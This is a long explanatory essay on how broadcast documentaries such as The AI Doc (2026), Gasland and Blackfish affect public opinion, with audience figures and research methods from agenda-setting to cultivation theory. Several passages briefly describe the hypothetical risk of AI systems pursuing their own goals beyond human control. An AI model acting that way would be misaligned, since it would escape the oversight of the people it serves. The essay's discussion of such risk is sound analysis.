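# How broadcast documentaries shape public perception of catastrophic AI risk

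## AI risk documentaries and how their effects are measured

AI risk documentaries are factual films and television programmes about the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause. The early ones, from the late 2010s, dealt mainly with surveillance, propaganda and military drones. In March 2026, a film that takes human extinction as its starting point opened in 786 American cinemas. Its interviewees include the heads of three leading AI companies, and it was on Netflix within six months. Its supporters hope that audiences will want new laws after seeing it. Researchers have tested whether films have similar effects, mostly using films about nuclear war and climate change, but such tests are harder to do well than they seem.

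Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale. It could result from misuse, such as using AI to design a biological weapon, or from AI systems that pursue their own goals and that people can no longer stop. Broadcasters tend to mention both together. In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, the Channel 4 News journalist Kennedy (2026) described the warnings of Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as ranging from bioweapons to a superintelligent AI that wipes out humanity. Deepfakes, lost jobs and intrusive surveillance can be serious but fall outside the definition. Nearly every AI film mixes these nearer harms with the catastrophic ones, so viewers who come away afraid of AI may mainly fear deepfakes.

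"Broadcast" also has to be read broadly. It used to mean that a channel transmitted a programme at a fixed hour, but a film can now go from a festival to cinemas, paid downloads and subscription services without ever having a scheduled slot. Length is a better test than how a film is distributed. A documentary of roughly 40 minutes or more has room to build an argument or tell a story, which a news item or short clip mostly lacks. The wider term "long-form media" also includes drama of that length.

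### The films

Chris Paine's *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018) covers topics from military drones to automated fake news in 78 minutes. In its best-known moment, Elon Musk warns that a digital superintelligence could become an "immortal dictator". Musk also paid for a weekend of free streaming in April 2018. Tonje Hessen Schei's *iHuman*, which premiered in Amsterdam in November 2019, focuses more on surveillance and the political power of technology companies, though several of its interviewees, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, are known for warning about losing control of AI. Both films came out before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people.

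Most of the current argument is about *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026), directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. It premiered at Sundance on 27 January 2026 and opened in American cinemas on 27 March. Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, builds the film around the fact that he is about to become a father and wants to know what sort of world his child will inherit. He asks his interviewees whether they would have a child today.

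*Movie Review*, by the blogger thezvi, goes through the film part by part. The film opens with the people who fear the worst. Jeffrey Ladish explains that power is useful for almost any goal, so a very capable AI could do terrible harm without hating people, just as road-builders don't hate the ants under the road. Eliezer Yudkowsky adds that anyone sharing a planet with much smarter beings that want other things would have poor chances. Roher is badly shaken, and *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (Muldowney and Bender, 2026) says his wife prompts him to look for hope. The optimists Peter Diamandis and Guillaume Verdon, who posts online as Beff Jezos, tell him that technology has improved human life before and will do so again. Critics of AI's present harms come next, including Emily Bender herself, a linguist, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, and the discussion turns to deepfakes,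 inequality and work.

Roher then covers the race between AI companies and conducts friendly interviews with some of the people running it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Musk agreed to an interview but was later too busy, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the non-profit Center for Humane Technology, argues for a narrow path between releasing everything without restraint and shutting down AI development. The film seems about to end with a hopeful series of shots of babies, but Roher instead closes by urging viewers to contact their representatives in Congress and support an international treaty.

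Reactions to this structure vary, which makes its effect harder to measure. thezvi, who shares the fear of extinction, found almost no argument in the optimists' case and thought attentive viewers would notice. The same review records praise from Verdon and from Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a treaty to stop the building of such systems. Muldowney and Bender call the film a vehicle for hype of the "doomer-booster variety" because, in their view, both those who predict doom and those who promote the technology exaggerate what it can do. If people with such different views can each find their own position in the film, or its opposite, there is no reason to expect an ordinary audience to draw one lesson. Some viewers may come out more worried and others reassured, and an average over all of them would hide both changes.

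Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* showed at the Tribeca festival in June 2026 and aired on the British broadcaster Channel 4 at 10pm on 12 November. Holt told Creamer (2026), in *BTS*, that the channel had asked for a film about AI in 2024 and that the makers, none of whom had a scientific background, decided early to leave out anything technical. They built the story around Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who left Google to speak freely about the dangers, and followed it through Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman to the current AI race. They also filmed Megan Garcia, whose son took his own life after a long relationship with a chatbot. Holt wanted an example of harm that was already happening, in a subject that might otherwise feel theoretical. That choice makes sense for a film, but researchers will struggle to tell whether Garcia's story or the story of the AI race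 moved the audience.

Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine* reached Sundance one day before *The AI Doc*, and Bender appears in both. Veatch attacks the industry's account of AI and traces the history of eugenic ideas among Silicon Valley's founders. Muldowney and Bender much prefer her film to *The AI Doc*. A viewer could easily come away angrier at AI companies and less inclined to believe that AI will cause human extinction. A survey question asking whether someone has "seen a documentary about AI" would therefore group together films that could have opposite effects.

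Television has also covered the subject. ABC, in *Watch 'AI and the Future of Us'*, announced a one-hour prime-time special with Oprah Winfrey for 12 September 2024, with Altman among the guests and a release on Hulu the next day. In October 2026, the mathematician Hannah Fry looked at machine learning on BBC Two. The Irish Times, in *The Future with Hannah Fry on BBC Two* (2026), used its headline to summarise the programme's concern that AI might put humans in zoos, as humans have done to gorillas. Programmes like these probably reach people who would never buy a ticket for a film about AI.

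### How many people have watched

Audience claims are based on either measured viewing or potential reach, which are easy to confuse. Measured viewing is a count of tickets, hours or households. Potential reach is the number of people who could watch, and it is nearly always much larger.

The firmest figures for *The AI Doc* are its box office takings. According to The Numbers, a database of film revenues, the film took $646,020 in its opening weekend and $1,271,825 over its 14-day domestic run. Takings fell 61% in the second weekend, although the film was still in all 786 cinemas. At an assumed $12 a ticket, the total is about 106,000 admissions, or well under one per thousand American adults. The opening weekend works out at about 68 tickets per cinema over three days.

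Home viewing began on 14 April and is much harder to count. The film went to the American streaming service Peacock, and the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc* page directed visitors there, as well as to a discussion guide and a campaign to join. By 15 September the film was on Netflix. In *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026), the Center for Humane Technology said that "hundreds of millions of people can now see" the film conveniently. This is an estimate of potential reach from an organisation whose founders appear in the film. Even that estimate should be lowered, because Netflix's *The AI Doc* page tells visitors from some countries that they cannot watch the title there.

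Netflix publishes weekly figures for its most popular titles, which give an upper limit on views for films that miss the list. It calculates views by dividing the total hours watched by the running time, so two people who each watch half a film count as one view, as does a family of four watching together. The Futon Critic's *Netflix Top 10* (2026) shows that *The AI Doc* was not among the ten leading English-language films in the week of 14–20 September. *Shrek*, in tenth place, had 2.2 million views, so *The AI Doc* had at most about that many. It was absent again the following week, when The Futon Critic put tenth place at 2.5 million. Its worldwide Netflix total for the two weeks was therefore at most about 4.7 million views, and may have been a small fraction of that. Viewing on Peacock, Amazon and YouTube would be additional.

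Documentaries can draw large audiences on Netflix, so the format alone does not explain the low placing of *The AI Doc*. For the following week, The Futon Critic lists 11.6 million views for the debut of *The Widower: 'Til Death Do Us Part*, a true-crime documentary. That is more than five times the most that *The AI Doc* could have had in the week it arrived.

A television programme's slot in the schedule also indicates only its potential reach. Channel 4 is free to every household in Britain with a television, but that does not show how many people watched Holt's film at ten o'clock on a Thursday night.

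### How researchers measure an effect

Measuring a documentary's impact requires knowing both how many people watched it and how watching affected them. The estimated effect on viewers can vary enormously depending on the comparison used.

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 adults, 1,000 choose to watch a television film about catastrophic AI risk. Before the broadcast, 60% of these future viewers agree that AI could cause human extinction, compared with 30% of everyone else, because people who care about a subject are more likely to watch a film about it. Social scientists call this selective exposure. The film raises agreement among viewers by five percentage points. In the same week, a serious and widely reported AI-driven hack raises agreement by four points among viewers and non-viewers alike. Afterwards, agreement is 69% among viewers and 34% among everyone else.

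Five research teams arrive, and each uses a different method.

| Method | What the team compares | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers against non-viewers, afterwards only | 69% with 34% | 35 points |
| Pre–post study of viewers | 69% with 60% | 9 points |
| Panel of viewers and non-viewers | a rise of 9 with a rise of 4 | 5 points |
| Randomised experiment | 42% with 37% | 5 points |
| Comparison of towns | 37.5% with 37% | 0.5 points |

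The team that only compares viewers with non-viewers overstates the documentary's effect sevenfold, because 30 of the 35 points of difference existed before anyone watched. Researchers often adjust for age, education or politics, which helps to the extent that those things explain who watches. But adjusting for them cannot remove the influence of a prior interest in AI that the researchers didn't ask about.

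In a pre–post study, researchers question the same people before and after a message, with or without a comparison group. Comparing viewers with their own earlier answers accounts for prior interest, but the effects of anything else that happened in the meantime get attributed to the film. This is a practical problem for *The AI Doc*. In October, Democracy Now! introduced its interview with Roher and Harris, also titled *The AI Doc* (2026), by noting that a number of AI-driven hacks and other incidents since the film's release had further alarmed people who study the subject. A comparison of opinion in March and October would include the effects of those incidents. If the two rounds of questions are only two hours apart, outside news matters much less, though people who have just answered a question about extinction may guess what the researchers hope to find.

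A panel is a group of people whom researchers question repeatedly, often over months. In the example, a panel gives the right answer because the non-viewers show how far opinion would have moved without the film. This works only because the hack moved both groups equally. If viewers were already more interested in AI, they might well have followed the story more closely and reacted more, and the panel would also overstate the film's effect. Panels are also the natural way to measure persistence, the share of an immediate effect that remains weeks or months later. If two of the five points are left after two months, persistence is 40%.

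In a randomised experiment, chance decides who sees the film. A team might recruit 1,000 townspeople, show the film to half of them and show the other half a programme about gardening. On average, the two groups start with the same opinions and read the same news, so a later difference between them is due to either the film or chance. With 500 people in each group, chance alone can easily shift the result by six points either way, so a film with a real effect of five points might appear to have no effect, or an effect of eleven points. To measure the effect to within two points, the team would need about 4,600 people per group, all watching a full programme. Researchers often test a paragraph of text or a two-minute clip instead, partly because it is much cheaper.

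Another weakness of experiments is that they show the film to people who would never have chosen it and who may pay more attention than they would at home. The results therefore measure the film's effect on a recruited audience. People who choose to watch the film may have less room to change their views, since many already agree with it, or they may be more receptive.

The last team compares the town with a similar one where the channel did not show the film, and finds a difference of half a point. This is correct, because a five-point change among the tenth of the town that watched averages out to half a point across the whole town. Comparing places also captures effects that the other methods mostly miss, such as viewers talking to their neighbours or a local newspaper taking up the subject. But two towns differ in many other ways, and an ordinary poll is too small to detect a half-point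 gap, so this method needs many places and very large samples. The result also shows how a film can strongly affect its audience and still leave national opinion almost unchanged.

### Reading the numbers

Researchers report effects in several units. A percentage-point change is the difference between two percentages, so a move from 37% to 42% is an increase of five percentage points. It is also a relative increase of about 14%, and press release writers sometimes choose this larger number.

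Many surveys use scales instead of yes-or-no questions. Researchers usually measure effects on these scales with the standardised difference, d, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation describes how widely individual answers spread around the average. Suppose people rate their worry about AI from 0 to 10, the film group averages 5.5, the gardening group averages 5.0, and the standard deviation is 2.5. Then d = 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2, which psychologists commonly call a small effect. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the film group is more worried than about 58% of the gardening group. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. The five-point shift in the invented town corresponds to a d of a little over 0.1.

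A correlation, r, describes how closely two things rise and fall together across many people, for instance hours of television and fear of crime. It runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means they have no straight-line relation. Its square gives the share of the variation in one that goes along with variation in the other, so an r of 0.1 accounts for 1%. In an experiment with two equal groups, a d of 0.2 equals an r of about 0.1. But an r from an ordinary survey has the same flaw as the comparison of viewers with non-viewers, because the number alone doesn't show whether television made people fearful or fearful people stayed in and watched television.

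### Four outcomes

"Public perception" covers several things that a film may move separately.

Belief that the risk is real is a judgement about the world, and a researcher might measure it by asking how likely AI is to cause human extinction this century. The question has to name extinction or loss of control, because someone who agrees that AI is "dangerous" may be thinking of job losses. Worry is a feeling, and it can change when belief does not. A person may have accepted for years that the danger exists and start to worry about it only after seeing a film. Roher told Democracy Now! "I'm really scared", and described struggling to keep what he had learned separate from the rest of his life.

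Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues. Pollsters usually measure it by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country, so respondents have to weigh AI against issues such as prices, health care and immigration. Many people say that extinction is possible and that it worries them, but then name the cost of living as the most important problem. Politicians have good reason to watch salience because issues that voters rank low seldom decide how they vote.

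Policy support is agreement with a specific government action. It depends on more than fear, because a frightened viewer may doubt that a treaty would work or distrust whoever would enforce it. It can also vary from one policy to another. *The AI Doc* closes with a plea for international agreement, but Harris also argues in it against shutting AI down. A survey of its audience might well find more support for safety rules but the same or less support for a complete halt, so the headline result would depend on which policy the pollster asked about.

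## Can one film change public opinion? The case for and the case against

The people behind *The AI Doc* expect a good deal from it. In *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"* (2026), a Center for Humane Technology podcast released the week the film opened, the organisation's co-founder Aza Raskin said "we need a Day After for AI". Raskin meant the 1983 television drama about nuclear war, which both hosts believe helped move Ronald Reagan towards disarmament. Tristan Harris, the other host, was a little more careful, saying that *The Day After* was no "magic bullet" but showed that a film can "nudge the world in a different direction".

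Their theory rests on what Harris calls common knowledge. Many people worry about AI but assume that their friends and relatives don't, because one person is upset about a nearby data centre while another enjoys writing software with a chatbot. If everyone has seen the same film, each person knows about the danger and knows that the others know too. This matters in politics because many people will act only if they expect others to join them. On Democracy Now!, Harris applied similar reasoning to the AI companies, arguing that the race will change once the fear of everybody losing becomes greater than each competitor's fear of losing to a rival.

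The theory also explains why the producers were so keen on cinemas. One of them, Daniel Kwan, recalled that strangers at test screenings were glad to have watched in a full theatre. But common knowledge depends more on a large audience than ordinary persuasion does. A film can persuade someone who watches it alone, but that person can't tell whether the neighbours have seen it too. This film's cinema audiences were too small to help much with that.

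Elsewhere in the same conversation, the filmmakers describe more modest goals. Ted Tremper, another producer, likes to call the film a "first date", meaning that it should leave people willing to hear more. Kwan hopes viewers will come away certain of only one thing, that the default path is not the one they want. The film could achieve both goals without making viewers think extinction is more likely.

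### From a cinema seat to a law

The campaign around the film is supposed to turn this willingness into legislation. The Center for Humane Technology describes the start of the process as "clarity creates agency" in *"The AI Doc" Opens Friday* (2026). Viewers are meant to understand the problem, then talk it over with friends and family using a discussion guide, and join a campaign called the Human Movement. Those who want details can read the AI Roadmap, which sets out seven principles and the laws, design standards and social norms that would put them into practice. When the film reached Netflix, the Center also asked people to share it with five others and host screenings. It hopes for "massive public pressure that shifts culture, law, and incentives".

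Viewers drop out at each step between watching a film and acting on it. Suppose that a million people watch, a fifth of them discuss the film seriously, a tenth of those join the movement, and a tenth of the joiners contact their representative in Congress. That leaves 2,000 people, or between four and five for each seat in the House of Representatives. These fractions are invented, but they don't seem too low. An opinion poll wouldn't detect a change in 2,000 people, but if they all lived in twenty towns, they could fill every council meeting for a year. So the campaign might work by mobilising a few people even if it persuades hardly anyone, and evidence against mass persuasion would do little to rule that out.

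The campaign covers more than catastrophic risk. Of the Center for Humane Technology's seven principles, safety testing before release and internationally agreed limits are the closest to that concern. The other five cover liability, manipulative design, jobs, personal data and the concentration of power. The campaign's allies include the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on extinction, and Fairplay, which campaigns on children and technology. A broad alliance is easier to recruit for, and it could get several laws passed without changing anybody's mind about extinction.

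### Attention, absorption and conversation

Academic research gives the strong view some support, starting with agenda-setting, the finding that the media influence which issues people consider important more easily than they influence people's opinions on those issues. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named the effect in 1972, after asking 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, about the main issues of the 1968 presidential campaign. The voters' ranking closely matched the amount of news coverage each issue received, with a correlation above 0.9. But editors may just have been covering what voters already cared about.

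Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder dealt with that objection in 1982 by editing the news themselves. Residents of New Haven, Connecticut, watched evening newscasts over a week, and a randomly chosen group saw versions with extra stories about weaknesses in American defence. In that group, defence rose from sixth to second place among national problems.

Those viewers had several exposures, whereas a documentary is a single exposure unless journalists take it up, as they sometimes do. Josh Fox's *Gasland* (2010) is about fracking, the practice of forcing water, sand and chemicals into shale to release natural gas. Its famous scenes show residents setting fire to their tap water. *No Fracking Way!* (Vasi, Walker and colleagues, 2015) tracked public discussion after HBO showed the film in June 2010. More than half of the newspaper articles that mentioned fracking that month also mentioned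 *Gasland*. Web searches for "fracking" rose then, and again around the film's Oscar nomination in early 2011.

Fox's argument spread less widely than his subject. After the HBO release, the word "water" rose from 1.2% to 1.6% of all words in Twitter messages about fracking, but fell from 2% to 1.1% in newspaper articles. Coverage made fracking an issue, as agenda-setting would predict, but didn't define the problem as the film did. This part of the study also has no comparison group.

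A film may also persuade by absorbing people. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) called this state "transportation" and measured it by asking readers, for instance, how far they had lost track of the room around them. In their best-known experiments, students read a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed agreed more with beliefs that the story implied, such as that psychiatric patients need closer supervision, and spotted fewer false notes in the text. The usual explanation is that absorbed people don't stop to argue with a story, though some readers may get absorbed because they already find its message plausible.

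This difficulty doesn't arise in experiments that compare people who received a story with people who didn't. Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard (2016) pooled dozens of these experiments and found average effects of r = 0.17 on beliefs, 0.19 on attitudes and 0.17 on intentions. An r of 0.17 is equivalent to a d of about 0.35. In the hypothetical town's randomised experiment, an effect that large would lift agreement from 37% to about 51%, a rise nearly three times as large as the one assumed. But researchers usually measure these effects within minutes of the story, in people who have agreed to pay attention. And a story's advantage over a plain argument is much smaller. Fuyuan Shen, Vivian Sheer and Ruobing Li (2015) pooled 25 studies of health messages and found an advantage of r = 0.063. Stories on video and audio did better than stories in print.

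An absorbing film can very probably shift the views of people who sit through it, but it is harder to say in which direction *The AI Doc* shifts them. Raskin told Center for Humane Technology listeners that people at Sundance wept, laughed and gasped, which sounds like absorption, though this was a festival audience. But Roher repeatedly changes his mind on screen as different interviewees persuade him, and an absorbed viewer presumably changes with him. Kwan saw this problem while making the film, because nuclear war has one basic worst case for a director to show, while AI has so many possible consequences that "you could make a million movies".

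The last mechanism is conversation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites research going back to the 1940s in which respected people in a community influenced voters more than the mass media did. If every viewer of *The AI Doc* told five others about it, the film would reach five times as many people second-hand as it did directly.

However, they would be hearing somebody else's version. Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026) describes a well-attended screening at the American college on 28 May, organised by a mathematics professor who expected the film to start a good discussion, which it did. The panel of professors agreed that the film amplified hype and anxiety that AI companies profit from, then discussed inequality, loneliness and finding a job. Students who came to learn about extinction heard several respected teachers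 tell them to worry about other things.

### *Gasland* and the fracking bans

Vasi and colleagues also tried to trace *Gasland*'s effect on local law, which hardly anyone has attempted for a documentary. They tracked 3,322 cities in Pennsylvania, Ohio, New York and West Virginia daily for 1,038 days, from July 2010 to May 2013. They recorded whether a screening had recently taken place within five miles, whether activists held an anti-fracking event and whether the city banned fracking. They estimated how much more likely an event became after a screening, adjusting for population, income, unemployment, voting, nearby wells and the number of local non-profits, among other things.

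An anti-fracking event was about 45% more likely on any given day in the two months after a screening, excluding the day of the screening. Over four months, the increase was only about 19%, with a margin of error that extends nearly to zero. Together, these figures suggest that little or no effect remained in the third and fourth months. The estimate for the day of the screening is about fourteenfold, but I would not rely on it because the events come from an activists' calendar, which may well have listed the screenings themselves.

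More than 240 cities in the region adopted bans, and cities near screenings were more likely to do so. Once Vasi and colleagues added protest events to their analysis, the link between screenings and bans was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the film led to bans indirectly, by prompting protests. But the estimated effect of screenings shrank by only about a fifth, from 0.63 to 0.51, so the protests they counted don't account for most of the association.

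A bigger problem is that activists tend to choose where a film like this plays. In New York and Pittsburgh, council members organised screenings. A group planning a campaign might show *Gasland* a month before a protest it would have held anyway, making the film look like the cause. The researchers tried to account for this by matching cities that had screenings with similar cities that didn't, and the two-month effect remained. But they could match only on recorded characteristics, which don't include a local group's plans. Randomly choosing among towns that had asked for a screening would have given a clearer answer.

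The study also doesn't measure opinion. A small group of determined people can get a small council to pass a ban without changing anyone else's mind. That should give the organisers of the Human Movement some encouragement, but a council that can ban drilling within its own boundaries can't stop a company in San Francisco from training a more powerful model.

### *Blackfish* and SeaWorld

*Blackfish* (2013) tells the story of Tilikum, a captive orca involved in three human deaths, and attacks the marine park company SeaWorld for keeping orcas. The best evidence of the film's effect on opinion comes from a fraud case. In its *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2018), the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market, accused SeaWorld of misleading investors about the damage the film had done. The company and its former chief executive paid more than $5 million to settle without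 admitting or denying the allegations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SeaWorld and its ex-CEO to pay $5 million* (2018).

The complaint quotes surveys by SeaWorld, which had no reason to exaggerate the film's effect. In January 2014, 20% of American consumers had heard of *Blackfish*. Among them, 28.1% said they were less likely to visit a marine park and 14.6% said they were more likely to. That is a net loss of 13.5 points in this group, or less than three points among all consumers. Around San Diego and Los Angeles, 35% had heard of the film. Of those, 46% said they were less likely to visit and 11% more likely, a net loss of about 12 points among all consumers there. The film's effect was perhaps four times as large in this area, where the subject was local news and the park was a short drive away.

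These surveys relied on people's own judgments of how they had changed, which are unreliable. Someone who was never going to visit SeaWorld can still say that the film put them off. The surveys also measured awareness, so their results combine viewers with people who had only heard about the controversy.

SeaWorld's attendance is firmer evidence, but more things could have caused it to change. The SEC put the year-on-year fall in the first quarter of 2014 at about 13%. Bad weather and a later Easter explain some of this, but the company's internal figures showed a decline in San Diego that neither could account for. National Geographic (2014) reported that attendance had already dropped 4.7% in the first nine months of 2013, before CNN broadcast the film to a mass audience in October, while revenue rose 2%.

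In *Nature documentaries as catalysts for change*, Boissat, Thomas-Walters and Veríssimo (2021) tried to rule out explanations other than *Blackfish* for the fall in SeaWorld's share price, one at a time. They compared the share price with the median for similar companies and asked 26 people with relevant knowledge to rate 16 possible causes. Fifteen ranked *Blackfish* first. A shortage of money among customers seemed an unlikely cause, because attendance at Universal Studios in Florida grew 14% in 2013 while attendance at SeaWorld's Orlando park fell 5%.

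The choice of informants weakens the result somewhat. Six had worked on the film or appeared in it, five worked for animal welfare groups, and SeaWorld refused to take part. The interviews also took place in 2018, when everyone involved had been hearing about the "Blackfish effect" for years. Even so, the informants gave considerable credit to other causes, including decades of earlier activism, SeaWorld's slow response and CNN's decision to show the film about 40 or 50 times.

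Institutions did eventually respond to *Blackfish*. SeaWorld stopped breeding orcas in March 2016, and California banned the practice that September. A state legislator had first proposed a ban in early 2014, citing the film as an inspiration. SeaWorld fought it, and a ban became law only after the company dropped its opposition. SeaWorld was also an unusually easy target because families could punish it by going to Disneyland instead. A viewer frightened by *The AI Doc* can cancel a chatbot subscription, but that would hardly slow an AI race between several companies and at least two countries.

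### The case for small effects

Sceptics can fairly object that researchers studied *Gasland* and *Blackfish* because the films had already succeeded. Vasi and colleagues concede that filmmakers release hundreds of political documentaries a year and that most produce little discussion or activism, so these two are unlikely to show what a typical documentary does.

A film's effect also depends on who watches it. Tremper told the Center for Humane Technology that, as far as the film team could tell, most people want to hear one thing about AI so that they never have to think about it again. On Netflix, those people can choose to watch something else. William Hart and colleagues (2009) pooled 91 experiments on selective exposure and found a moderate preference (d = 0.36) for information that agrees with what people already believe. Lack of interest probably keeps more people away than disagreement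 does.

Michael Moore's *Fahrenheit 9/11* (2004), an attack on President George W. Bush, is a well-studied example. Natalie Stroud (2007) used a large national survey from the election year and found that people's politics helped predict whether they saw the film. Stroud then compared viewers with people who had not seen it but said they intended to, who should resemble viewers much more than the general public does. The viewers still held more negative opinions of Bush. The film may therefore have changed its audience's opinions, but Bush's strongest opponents were probably also the first to see it, which could explain some of the difference.

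Few documentaries get anywhere near Moore's audience, and the published figures count very different things.

| Film | Audience | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| *Fahrenheit 9/11* | about 19 million | American cinema tickets, worked out from takings |
| *Blackfish*, first CNN broadcast | 472,000 | viewers aged 25 to 54 only |
| *Blackfish*, one month | nearly 21 million | total viewers, as Boissat and colleagues report |
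| *Gasland* on HBO | 1.4 million | a guess that 5% of subscribers watched |
| *The Social Dilemma* | over 150 million | a promotional claim |
| *The AI Doc* in cinemas | about 106,000 | tickets, worked out from takings |

The claim about *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix film about social media that also featured Harris, comes from the Milken Institute's profile of him. Even if the claim is right, the film's effect on law is hard to see. In March 2026, juries in California and New Mexico found Meta and Google liable for harmful design, and the Center for Humane Technology counts those verdicts as part of its movement. But they came six years after the film, and parents, lawyers and state attorneys general had done a great deal in between.

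Older research suggests that a film will mostly strengthen the existing views of the people who do watch it. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet interviewed voters in Erie County, Ohio, up to seven times during the 1940 presidential campaign. The campaign reinforced the original choice of about half of them and converted about 8% from one candidate to the other. Joseph Klapper (1960) reviewed the research of the next two decades and concluded that mass communication usually reinforces opinions, because people choose, interpret and remember messages in ways that suit them. Raskin's response to *The AI Doc* fits this pattern. He had worked for the cause for years, and said that seeing the film with an audience "recommitted me to the cause".

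Supporters of the strong view have two decent replies. The first is that reinforcement can be valuable if it gets people who already agree to take action. The second is that Klapper made an exception for new issues, on which people don't yet have opinions to defend. Catastrophic AI risk was new to most people in 2018. It is less new now, after several years of headlines, so *The AI Doc* probably has less room to form first impressions than the earlier films had.

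News may influence public opinion more than film does. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, the 2023 statement on extinction risk and the summit at Bletchley Park. Searches rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Search data don't measure what people believed, and none of those warnings was a film. But the episode fits the sceptics' view that events move the public more than arguments do. It also fits the research on stories, since the death of a particular teenager caught the public's attention. The news of September 2026 is likely to make any effect of the Netflix release very hard to find.

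### Where the two views part

Much of this disagreement is about facts that somebody could check, such as who watches. The strong view holds only if a film reaches either a large audience that wasn't worried before or a smaller one that includes future organisers. A survey of *The AI Doc*'s viewers that included their earlier opinions would show whether it has reached either.

It is also unclear how far those viewers move. The pooled experiments on stories imply a shift of about 14 percentage points straight after a message, under favourable conditions. Lazarsfeld's study of voters suggests that most people keep the side they started on. Both could be true of the same film if viewers who already fear AI become more worried and no one else starts to fear it.

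The two sides also disagree about how much it matters whether a film's effect lasts. The effect of a *Gasland* screening faded within about two months, whereas California took two and a half years to pass its orca law. A sceptic would say that viewers lose the feeling long before a law comes to a vote. The campaign's organisers would answer that viewers don't have to stay frightened as long as some of them join a group that keeps working. If they are right, the number of Human Movement members still active after a year is more informative than any exit poll.

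Finally, institutions have to respond. Town councils could ban fracking and SeaWorld could stop breeding orcas without anyone else's agreement. The treaty that Roher asks for at the end of his film would need at least the American and Chinese governments to agree, and no documentary has yet been shown to bring about such an agreement.

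## The view that repeated exposure matters more than any single film

George Gerbner, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, expected any one television programme to have little effect, but thought years of similar stories might teach people what the world is like without their noticing. American adults in the 1970s reported watching about three hours a day, and one evening's programmes were much like the next. Gerbner therefore thought that looking for changes after people watched a programme was the wrong way to study television. Both believers and sceptics judge documentaries this way.

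Gerbner and his colleague Larry Gross set out this idea in the 1976 article "Living with Television". The process became known as cultivation, the slow shaping of beliefs about the world by long-term, repeated exposure to television's messages. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research* entry, cultivation researchers treat all television programmes as one system and ask whether it keeps beliefs stable or shifts them over generations. By this reasoning, *The AI Doc* is one programme among thousands and might matter mainly because it repeats what viewers have seen many times before. A before-and-after survey could fail to detect this effect, because beliefs that viewers already held wouldn't change.

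### Counting violence and comparing viewers

Cultivation researchers begin by counting what television shows. Coders for *Violence profile no. 11* (Gerbner, Gross and colleagues, 1980) examined 1,674 programmes from 1967 to 1979. They recorded only clear physical violence, in which a character hurt or killed someone or credibly threatened to. From 1969 onwards, about 55% of major characters in prime-time drama took part in violence as attackers or victims, as did 79% in children's weekend programmes. Some groups of characters were in more danger than others. For every older woman who committed violence in prime time, six were victims.

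The researchers then sorted people by how much television they watched. Gerbner generally counted four hours a day or more as heavy viewing and less than two as light. In the 1978 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults, about a quarter of respondents fell into each group.

Both groups answered questions that had a "television answer", meaning one closer to life on screen than to real life. Some questions were about facts. For instance, Gerbner and Gross asked whether about 1% or 5% of working men had jobs in law enforcement and crime detection. The true figure was about 1%, but television is full of detectives, so 5% was the television answer. Other questions were about general attitudes, such as whether most people can be trusted. Statistics can't settle that, but a person who watches murders on television every evening might well become more suspicious.

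The main measure is Gerbner's cultivation differential. The textbook site A First Look defines it as the gap between comparable light and heavy viewers in the percentage who give the television answer. If 40% of light viewers and 48% of heavy viewers answer 5% to the police question, the differential is eight percentage points.

Such questions are harder to write about catastrophic AI risk. Nobody knows the true probability that AI will cause human extinction, so a researcher can't call a high estimate wrong the way 5% was wrong. At most, a survey could show that heavy viewers' estimates are closer to what they see on screen.

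### Mainstreaming and resonance

By 1980, Gerbner's team had noticed that the link between heavy viewing and mistrust differed between groups. Non-white respondents were more mistrustful than white respondents overall, but the heavier viewers among them were less mistrustful than the lighter viewers. Among white respondents, heavier viewers were more mistrustful. The team used the term "mainstreaming" for this pattern, in which heavy viewers from different groups hold more similar views than light viewers from those groups do.

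Mainstreaming may also apply to new technologies. *Fictional scenarios, real concerns* (Eichmeier, Bao et al., 2023) reports a national American survey on human genome editing, in which liberals and conservatives who paid more attention to science fiction had more similar levels of concern than those who paid less.

Mainstreaming could hide a large effect of stories about AI. Suppose that, among people who see few such stories, 20% of programmers and 50% of retired teachers think that AI could escape human control. Among people who see many, the figures are 33% and 37%. If each audience has as many programmers as retired teachers, the average is 35% in both. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the stories had no effect, although the gap between programmers and teachers had shrunk from 30 points to four.

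Gerbner's team also described resonance, which means that television has a stronger influence on people whose own lives match what it shows. Among people living in high-crime areas, for example, heavy viewing was especially strongly linked to seeing the world as mean and dangerous. Resonance should be weaker for catastrophic AI risk than it was for crime, because hardly anyone has personal experience of an AI that nobody could stop. A translator who has lost work to a chatbot might find that experience reflected in several films about machines replacing people, but it would presumably resonate with stories about jobs rather than catastrophe.

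### How large the effect is

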